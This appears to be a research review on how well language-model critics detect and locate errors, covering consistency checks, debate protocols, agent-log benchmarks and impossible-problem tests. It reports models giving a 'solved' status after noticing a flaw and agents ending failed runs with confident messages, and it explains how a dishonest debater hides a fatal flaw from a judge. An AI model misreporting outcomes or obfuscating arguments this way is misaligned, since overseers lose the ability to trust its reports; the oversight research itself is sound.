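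Sinha and colleagues found this second effect in a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

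To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length, the researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a correct history but less accurate after a flawed one. Telling models to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

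Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers, so the models may have ignored them rather than noticed the errors.

In a separate test, the researchers measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 could add 2,176, which implies a reliability of about 99.99% per step if its errors were independent. Accumulated error is therefore a smaller problem for simple, repetitive steps than the 37% figure suggests. Steps in a legal or scientific argument are more difficult, and their reliability is harder to measure.

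### Checks that don't need a location

A global check tests the conclusion, or the argument as a whole, without going through the steps. For example, putting the answer x = 7 back into 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 gives 15 on one side and 19 on the other, so the answer is wrong. This check is equally short whether the solution had three steps or 300, so a long solution doesn't make it less reliable.

However, the check must not repeat the original mistake. The solver in this example had multiplied out 3(x − 2) as 3x − 2. If the checker does the same, the left side becomes 3 × 7 − 2 = 19, which matches the right side, and the wrong answer passes.

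| Global check | Example | Where it works best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the result | Substituting x into the equation, or running a program on known cases | Algebra, programming | The result is wrong only in cases nobody tested |
| Comparing totals | Debits must equal credits, and energy before must equal energy after | Accounting, physics | Two errors cancel |
| Looking for contradictions | A report gives a town 4,000 train commuters on page 2 and 9,000 on page 30 | Any long text | All the claims are wrong but agree |
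| Deriving the result again | Computing an area by two methods | Mathematics, engineering | Both derivations share a mistake |
| Looking for implausible consequences | A sales forecast implies more buyers than the country has people | Wherever the critic has background knowledge | A surprising conclusion is true |

A second derivation can also flag an error where there is none. If it has 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, it will contain a mistake about 63% of the time and may then contradict a correct answer. It is a good check only if it is shorter or more reliable than the original, as when a model redoes a single sum and corrects a planted error without mentioning it.

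Mathematics, programming, accounting and physics offer many global checks because their results have to satisfy equations, tests or conservation laws. In history, law and philosophy, critics mostly have to look for contradictions and implausible consequences. These are less conclusive, because a word may have different senses in two claims that seem to conflict. Overseers therefore often most need a critic that notices accumulated error in the fields with the weakest checks.

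### Contradictions in answers that nobody can grade

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used contradictions to find mistakes without knowing the right answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which. In general, they look for questions x₁, x₂, … whose relation P guarantees a relation Q between the true answers, and test whether the model's answers f(x) satisfy it:

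P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Even Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level, sometimes evaluates positions inconsistently. Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. But in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent when asked to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail to the suspect but approved it for a version of the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

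Fluri and colleagues also tested whether prompting a model to follow one rule would help it follow others. They gave GPT-4 one worked example and told it to write the opposite of each forecasting question, then answer both together. The table shows how often its answers strongly violated each rule.

| Rule | Sets of questions | Original prompt | Prompt with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
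| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 175 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording must not change the forecast | 104 | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt greatly improved the consistency it targeted, but there is no sign that the benefit carried over. The two increases each come from only five sets of questions, so they are weak evidence that the prompt did harm. GPT-3.5 improved on opposites and on Bayes' rule but got worse on rewording. These models are now old, and one prompt is a narrow test of transfer.

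The experiment also doesn't show whether a model can notice its own contradictions, because the researchers, not the model, compared the answers. Passing the checks doesn't show that the forecasts are good either, since a model that answered 50% to every question would satisfy all three rules.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In a debate, knowing that the other side's argument is wrong may not be enough to win. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less about physics. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it rests on five premises:

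1. A few false steps are enough to make the dishonest argument invalid.
2. The argument is so large that checking steps at random is unlikely to turn up a false one.
3. Neither debater knows where the false steps are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.
4. Some honest arguments are just as long and fragile, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about them.
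5. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would be able to find a flaw in the honest argument if there were one.

If all five hold, the judge sees nearly the same thing whether or not the argument is sound. In both cases, one debater trusts a long argument, the other doubts it, and almost every step the judge checks is true.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way, which gives four claims with exactly one false. Ten rounds give 1,024 claims, still with only one false, and a judge who checked 50 of them at random would find the false one about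 5% of the time.

The fifth premise is the easiest to challenge. In another example, the debaters argue about whether RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored, has any prime factors. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. The judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, and trust the honest argument for that reason.

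Barnes and Christiano accept this but don't expect the example to cause trouble in practice. But they say they could build arguments without such a giveaway for all the physics questions they were studying. According to a reply in the comments under their post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

The honest debater in these cases already has the skill that Recchia describes, but it doesn't help because the dishonest debater can also claim to have noticed an error. A global check would settle the dispute only if the judge could run it or had good reason to trust the result.

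*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example with 1,024 claims, the estimator could give each a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any of these numbers is wrong.

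Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. But some sound arguments also lose. If a conclusion depends on 1,024 true claims all holding, the estimator can very slightly lower the probability it gives each claim and leave the conclusion in doubt. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. If every argument the prover can find for a true conclusion is unstable, the protocol rejects that conclusion.

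The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how that version defined stability. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition. The theorem is still about idealised debaters and doesn't show that trained models would learn to play this way.

### Long traces

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested critics on much longer traces than those in BIG-Bench Mistake. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 traces by three early reasoning models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average about 4,400 tokens (words or word fragments), and the researchers divided each into sections, 16 on average. Annotators with advanced degrees marked the sections that contained errors, and critics had to find all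 of those sections.

GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8. It found 57% of the faulty sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4 and o1-preview 27.0, so early reasoning models had no advantage as critics. The best process reward model scored 29.2. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and the later results on BIG-Bench Mistake suggest that newer reasoning models would do better.

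Critics that read the whole trace did much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which score one section after another, were less affected by length but performed worse overall. Critics were also better at finding miscalculations than poor strategies (DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had F1 scores of 36 and 23, respectively). This suggests that critics may struggle to notice accumulated errors, because a poor strategy can consist of steps that are each correct.

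Critics did worse on their own work. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. The traces contained many attempts at self-checking, but about two thirds of these did not help the model reach the right answer.

DeltaBench measures whether critics can locate errors, so it provides little evidence about whether they notice that something is wrong. He et al. selected traces that were likely to contain errors, and a critic that failed to mark the right section may still have had good reason to doubt the conclusion.

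### Failures in agent logs

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Its log can run to dozens of steps, and the agent may finish with a confident message even though the task has failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. A critic has to name the agent most responsible for the failure and the exact step where the error occurred. Because every run in the collection failed, Who&When does not test whether a critic can tell that a run has failed.

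The first methods identified the step containing the decisive error in 25.5% of the runs in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the 126 runs in the easier part. GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests, compared with 12% for random guessing. Locating the decisive error in these logs remains hard for the strongest models, although *CatchBench* cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

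Training on runs with the mistaken step labeled helps models find errors. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the developers of AgenTracer trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs labeled this way, and it then did better than larger models on Who&When. But this training teaches a model to locate errors, and the labels are expensive. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a program can often collect failed runs automatically, whereas marking the decisive step takes experts. Its method finds likely errors by comparing a run with other failed runs that have no marked steps.

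The idea of a single decisive step is doubtful. TRAIL, another collection of agent logs, marks every error in a run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that 81% of 143 TRAIL logs contain more than one marked error, with an average of about four. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) partly allows for this uncertainty by also reporting a score in which answers within a fixed number of steps of the marked one count as correct.

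### Detection and location on the same runs

Naagarajan and Streif measured both error detection and error location in agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. The final state of the database determines whether a run succeeded, which amounts to a global check. Without access to that state, their detector compares the agent's activations before each action with those from successful runs and uses the largest difference as the run's score.

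On 660 runs by a Llama agent, 596 of them failures, the detector ranked a random failure above a random success 79% of the time. Removing the effect of run length lowered this to 68%. Mistral-24B, which judged the written logs, called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence in that verdict separated failures from successes no better than chance. The activations and the verdicts come from different models, so this comparison doesn't establish that a model has a readable signal it fails to report. The logs may also not contain enough evidence, because a successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one.

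The detector would still produce many false alarms. If it flagged 10% of successful runs, its precision would be 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% do. These figures imply a recall of about 63% and a d′ of about 1.6.

On a smaller set of 165 runs, the same activations again separated failures from successes fairly well (78%). But the most unusual step matched the labeled error location in only 53% of the failed airline runs and 12% of the failed shop runs. Always choosing the last step matched it in 88% of the failed airline runs and 96% of the failed shop runs.

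Much of this gap between detection and location comes from the labels. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the larger set of runs to find each decisive error, the first action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) had one. In the rest, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and the label by convention marks the point where it gave up. A critic has no decisive error to locate in these runs, and only whether the run failed has a definite answer. When the researchers told Mistral-24B about the labeling convention, its accuracy on the airline runs rose from 41% to 85%. Other agents fail differently. In a telecom test with GPT-4.1, 87% of failures had a decisive error.

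Detecting that something went wrong isn't always easier for a critic than locating the mistake. On BIG-Bench Mistake, GPT-4 located about half of the mistakes, but its predictions of which final answers were wrong were barely better than making the same prediction every time. Zhao and colleagues also measure both skills, but they use different sets of runs for each, so the scores for the two skills can't be compared directly.

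### The dataset that Recchia proposed

Recchia suggests building a dataset to train models to notice accumulated error. The first step is to collect arguments that reach wrong conclusions through errors subtle enough that leading models miss them. Some could come from existing datasets, and people could write others. A model could also insert subtle errors into correct arguments and adjust the arguments to support a wrong conclusion. The researchers would then keep the cases that fool the same model.

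For each argument, the researchers would next look for a way the model could detect an error without locating it, such as substituting a solution back into its equation. They would then fine-tune a model on examples of these checks, including checks of sound arguments that find nothing wrong, and test whether it got better at detecting errors in other domains and at other levels of difficulty.

Nobody seems to have built such a dataset. Recchia's project covers outright errors and misleading arguments. DeltaBench has subtle errors in long arguments, but its labels locate and explain the errors. Fluri and colleagues' forecasting questions come with global checks but no worked examples of a model using those checks to catch an error. Logs of failed and successful agent runs are plentiful, but they show whether the result was right, not how a critic could have known.

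Whether such training transfers is therefore untested, apart from hints such as the forecasting prompt that improved one kind of consistency but not the others. Naagarajan and Streif report that their detector worked almost as well when its successful runs came from the other domain, but they warn that it doesn't transfer cleanly between domains and needs new successful runs for each agent.

The dataset would be easiest to build in algebra and programming, but in those fields an ordinary program can often run the check without a trained critic. The training would be most useful if it taught a model to devise a suitable check for an unfamiliar argument. A model that had only learned to substitute numbers into equations could not use that method to check an argument about who caused a war.

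## Whether finding errors is separate from solving the problem

A model that can solve an equation can usually tell when someone else's answer to it is wrong. Newer models may therefore be better at finding errors in many domains simply because they know more and reason better. If so, examples of marked errors would have no separate skill to bring out, and developers would get better critics mainly by building better models.

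### What the general-capability account predicts

According to the general-capability account, a critic checks work mainly by redoing all or part of it, so it finds errors only where it can solve the problem. On this account, critics improve in many subjects at once because they have become better at solving problems in those subjects.

| What researchers can observe | If error-finding depends on solving | If error-finding is a separate skill |
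|---|---|---|
| Ranking of models | About the same for both | Some good solvers are poor critics |
| Problems a model can't solve | It misses the errors in them | It finds some of these errors |
| Training or prompts aimed at error-finding | They help only if solving improves | They help even if solving stays the same |
| Errors that leave the final answer right | Harder to find than others | About as easy to find as others |

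The last row applies to a critic that works out its own answer and rejects any solution with a different one. Let c be the probability that the critic's answer is right, and k the probability that a wrong answer of its own happens to match the wrong answer it is checking. Then

hit rate = 1 − (1 − c)k

false-alarm rate = 1 − c

If k is 10% and c falls from 90% to 50%, the hit rate falls only from 99% to 95%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 50%. On hard problems, such a critic would still reject nearly all wrong answers, but also half of the right ones.

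*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports much the same pattern in real models. Harder problems mainly made them worse at recognising correct answers, and had less effect on how well they rejected wrong ones. According to another model that read the critics' reasoning, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems contained a mistake in the critic's own solution. So critics often check an answer by solving the problem themselves. The other 61% need a different explanation, except where that model missed a mistake.

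Comparing answers can only detect an error. Being able to solve the problem may not be enough to locate or explain it.

### Correlations across models and tasks

In *CriticBench* (2024), models that solved more problems also judged answers better, and the two abilities rose at almost the same rate. Developers had trained these models mainly to produce answers, so judging seems to have improved along with solving. The improvement from GPT-4 to o3 on BIG-Bench Mistake fits this. In *CriticBench*, the ability to correct answers was less closely related to solving, and weaker models tended to make answers worse when they revised them.

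Among the 12 models Kamoi and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, were right more often when they reported an error, but they caught fewer errors. The more capable models were therefore more cautious about reporting errors, but these correlations can't show whether they were also better at telling errors from correct answers.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models judge solutions more accurately on tasks they find easier to solve. Part of that correlation may be automatic. If models solve 80% of the problems in one set and 30% in another, a critic that approves every solution without checking will be right 80% of the time on the first set and 30% on the second. The paper also measures the gain from using a critic, which had essentially no correlation with solving accuracy when models judged their own solutions.

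Even a real correlation between error-finding in two subjects doesn't show that they share a skill, because solving ability could produce it. Partial correlation removes that influence. If a and b are models' error-finding scores in law and medicine, s is their solving score, and r is the ordinary correlation between two of these,

r(a, b without s) = (r_ab − r_as r_bs) / √[(1 − r_as²)(1 − r_bs²)]

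Suppose the two error-finding scores correlate at 0.8. If each correlates with solving at 0.6, their partial correlation after controlling for solving is 0.69, which would suggest a shared skill beyond solving. If each instead correlates with solving at 0.9, the partial correlation is about −0.05, and solving explains all of the correlation between the two scores.

Factor analysis extends this idea to many tests. It models each score as a weighted sum of a few underlying factors plus noise, and chooses the weights that best reproduce the correlations between tests. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied it to the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, none of which is error-finding. They named each factor after the benchmarks that depended on it most, for example "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning".

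That is weak evidence against a separate skill, since a factor can appear only if several of the benchmarks depend on it. The benchmarks that Maimon and colleagues discuss mostly test question answering, summarising and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The eight factors are also no evidence against a single general ability, because the method assumes that factors are uncorrelated and so tends to split up anything that all the tests share. Benchmarks with the same format often depended on different factors, as a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of trivia questions did. This matters for transfer, because an error-finding test in physics might likewise have more in common with other physics tests than with error-finding tests in law.

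### Solving and checking the same problems

A more direct test is to have a model solve a problem and, separately, check someone else's solution to it. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, did this with GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 800 ProcessBench items. When checking, the models had to give the number of the first wrong step or indicate there was none. The table shows how often they were right.

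| Model and problem set | Problems it had solved | Problems it had not solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% |

These differences may have little to do with finding errors, which would weaken their support for the general-capability account. Nearly all the correct verdicts were on sound solutions. When a solution was flawed, the models named the right step only 5% to 10% of the time. Judging from the published scores, about 48% of the GSM8K solutions and 39% of the MATH solutions were sound. A critic that never reported an error would therefore have matched or beaten the models' overall accuracy in three of the four cases. Such a critic would also do better on the problems GPT-4 can solve, because those problems tend to be easier and the other models that wrote the solutions are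 more likely to have got them right.

The scoring is also doubtful. GPT-5 scored 9.2 on ProcessBench's main measure for GSM8K, while the older o1-mini scored 93.2 when Zheng and colleagues tested it. A mismatch in how the models and the answer key number the steps could explain much of this gap. One solution falsely claimed that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 quoted and corrected that claim but got no credit because it called it step 3 instead of step 2. GPT-5's score of 30.5% for solving the MATH problems is also too low to take at face value.

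Zhang and colleagues describe cases where GPT-4 succeeded at either solving a problem or checking a solution to it, but not both. In a problem about counting someone's good days in a month, GPT-4 reached the right answer but blamed a later step in someone else's solution than the experts did. In two other problems, it gave a wrong answer but correctly approved a sound solution. However, approving a sound solution is weak evidence of checking skill when a model approves most solutions.

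*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides a better comparison. Three leading models wrote solutions to very hard, open-ended mathematics problems, experts marked each step, and each model then judged its own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. If a model had approved all its own steps, the two shares would have been equal, so where most steps were right, the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. They had made these errors themselves, which counts against a strict version of the account. A looser version is still possible, in which a model has the knowledge to avoid a mistake but sometimes slips, and checking gives it a second chance.

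### Work that is easier to check than to solve

Some problems take much less work to check than to solve. Solving a hard Sudoku can require a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that Sudoku is one of the tasks where critics do well compared with solvers and where using them helps most. Another is 3SAT, in which the solver must satisfy a long list of short logical conditions at the same time.

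For some tasks, checking an answer can take the same work or knowledge as producing it. The obvious way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, is to do the multiplication again. Recalling a fact is similar, since someone who doesn't know the year a treaty was signed can't tell that a stated year is wrong. The paper cites Song and colleagues (2025), who found that models could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall.

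The general-capability account therefore holds best for tasks that have no short check, and tasks like Sudoku are an exception. Which other tasks are exceptions depends partly on what the critic knows. For example, a critic can quickly test a large matrix product by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and comparing the results. If it knows this test, it can check a product that it would probably get wrong if it had to compute it. Worked examples might teach or bring out such checks without making the model a better solver.

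*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) seems to extend the exception to medicine. Models decided whether a statement followed from a medical text, and a second stage judged whether their reasoning was valid. Those judgements were often right more than 70% of the time, even when the models had solved fewer than half of the cases. But if the models solve only 30% of cases, a second stage that rejects everything is right 70% of the time. Accuracy was between 20% and 60% on the hardest type of case, which required combining several pieces of information.

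### FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues tested critics on expert-checked errors in a much wider range of subjects. FindTheFlaws consists of five datasets:

- Adversarial MedQA has 222 model-written solutions to medical exam questions. The researchers selected the questions adversarially, and all the errors are ones that models made by themselves.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has 382 solutions to graduate-level science questions. Experts wrote the flawed ones.
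- Modified TheoremQA has 190 model-written solutions to questions that require applying a theorem, half of them flawed.
- Python650 has 1,266 samples based on programming exercises. Models wrote arguments for and against proposed programs, and experts annotated them.
- CELS has model-written answers about US law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a grammar based on formal logic. Experts judged the answers sentence by sentence.

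Where the researchers asked models to introduce flaws, people reviewed the results, and experts improved or rewrote some of them. The tests used only samples that experts marked as reliable and left out CELS sentences on which experts reached no majority verdict.

Critics had to say whether the work was correct or flawed and, if it was flawed, name the error. A Claude model decided whether the named error was the one the expert had found. The verdict score is F1 with *correct* work as the positive class, so a critic that approves everything can score quite well. For comparison, the table includes the score such a critic would get, calculated from the number of correct and flawed items in each set.

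| Dataset | Verdict, approving everything | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Error named, best model | Error named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.437 | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.344 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.667 | 0.799 | | 0.691 | (0.785) |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.667 | 0.872 | | 0.874 | (0.905) |
| Python650, programs | 0.666 | 0.981 | 0.984 | | |
| Python650, arguments | 0.508 | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.596 |
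| Python650, right verdict for a wrong reason | | | | 0.401 | 0.264 |
| CELS, law | 0.671 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.587 |
| CELS, Lojban | 0.552 | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| CELS, surgery | 0.814 | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.846 |

The figures in parentheses come from o3, which received a correct solution along with the flawed one. The expert scores are not an upper limit on human performance. In Adversarial MedQA, for example, they come from a single clinician, while several clinicians contributed to the answer key.

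On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the errors. A critic that only compares answers would show the same pattern. GPT-4o may also have detected that something was wrong without being able to identify the error, as Saunders and colleagues suspected of their models.

Skill at naming errors also varied by subject. o3-mini did well on the science questions but very poorly on law, although the law set contains only 40 answers. Only o3 matched the experts on Lojban, and the other models were significantly worse. Few people write in Lojban, so most models were probably trained on little of it. Both results fit the idea that a critic has to know the subject, and they are hard to reconcile with a single error-finding skill that works equally well in every subject.

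The figures in parentheses allow a rough test of how much knowing the solution helps. On GPQA Diamond Plus, o3 scored 69% for naming the error without a correct solution, the highest of any model, and 79% with one. If every miss had come from not knowing how to solve the problem, the correct solution should have removed nearly all of them, but about two thirds remained. Some of the remaining misses are probably disagreements about which error came first. The confidence intervals for the two scores also overlap, and the comparison favours the version with the correct solution, because o3 no longer had to work out whether there was an error.

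The prediction about errors that leave the final answer right can be tested on Python650. Some of its arguments correctly call a program sound or faulty but give a wrong reason. The best model named the flaw in 40% of these arguments, and in 77% of those with the wrong verdict. A critic that looks mainly at the conclusion would show such a drop. But the experts' rate also fell, from 60% to 26%, so these flaws are hard for people to find too, or hard to describe consistently.

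### Errors in scientific papers

A critic reading a scientific paper has no set problem to solve, so on the general-capability account, finding errors must depend on knowledge of the field instead. *FLAWS* tests this in machine learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 inserted 713 errors into papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each error undermines one of its paper's main claims. Critics then listed the passages they judged most likely to contain a serious error.

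GPT 5 included the inserted error among its first three passages 19.2% of the time and among its first ten 39.1% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 15.7% and 19.8%. A reviewer using GPT 5's ten-passage lists would read about 26 passages for each inserted error found, although some of the others may contain real mistakes that the conference reviewers missed. All five models were among the leading ones in 2025 and were far better than most people at answering questions about machine learning, but this broad knowledge did not make them reliable critics of papers in the field.

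The wording of the request also mattered in an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah (2023), which *FLAWS* cites. They wrote 13 short papers, each with a deliberate error. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. The model was the same in both cases, so general capability can't explain the difference.

Errors inserted on purpose may be easier or harder to find than errors researchers actually make. Son and colleagues (2025) instead collected 91 errors that people had marked in 83 real papers. Retraction notes take less work to collect, but they are often vague about what was wrong, and a critic may then lose marks for finding a different real error.

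### Impossible engineering problems

The newest evidence concerns errors in a problem rather than in its solution. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable problem and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Two independent numerical methods confirmed every answer. Yang and Wang required 14 models to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and did not warn them in the prompt that a problem might be flawed.

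In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The other figures imply that its left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge shows that end 2.84 mm lower. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole calculation on the false reading.

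Models that solved more problems generally rejected more impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate test problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only seven.

The models sometimes found the flaw in a problem but did not report it in the status they gave. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 impossible problems, and in 11 of these replies the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and gave the status "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would see the warning, but a program that reads only the status would not. AI raters, not people, classified these replies, though numerical checks supported the classification.

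Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" in the prompt and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The new prompt still did not tell the models to check the problem. The table compares its results with those from a fresh run of the original prompt.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Valid problems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
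| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 | 0 → 2 |

Opus 4.8 rejected 21 more impossible problems while solving five fewer valid ones, which is the opposite of what the general-capability account predicts. A lower threshold doesn't explain the change either, because d′ rises from about 1.6 to 3.5 (after adding half a case to each count, a standard correction for rates of 0% and 100%). In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, so the new answer format probably led it to check the problem as well as to report what it found. The model already had the ability, and a few words about how to answer brought it out without any examples.

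These results come from five types of problem, which the researchers chose partly because Sonnet 5 had failed on them. Scores can also vary a lot between runs. With the original prompt, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in its first three runs but only 12 in the fresh run, which began about a day later. The gap of 21 between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is larger than any of these differences, but GPT-5.5's score comes from a single run.
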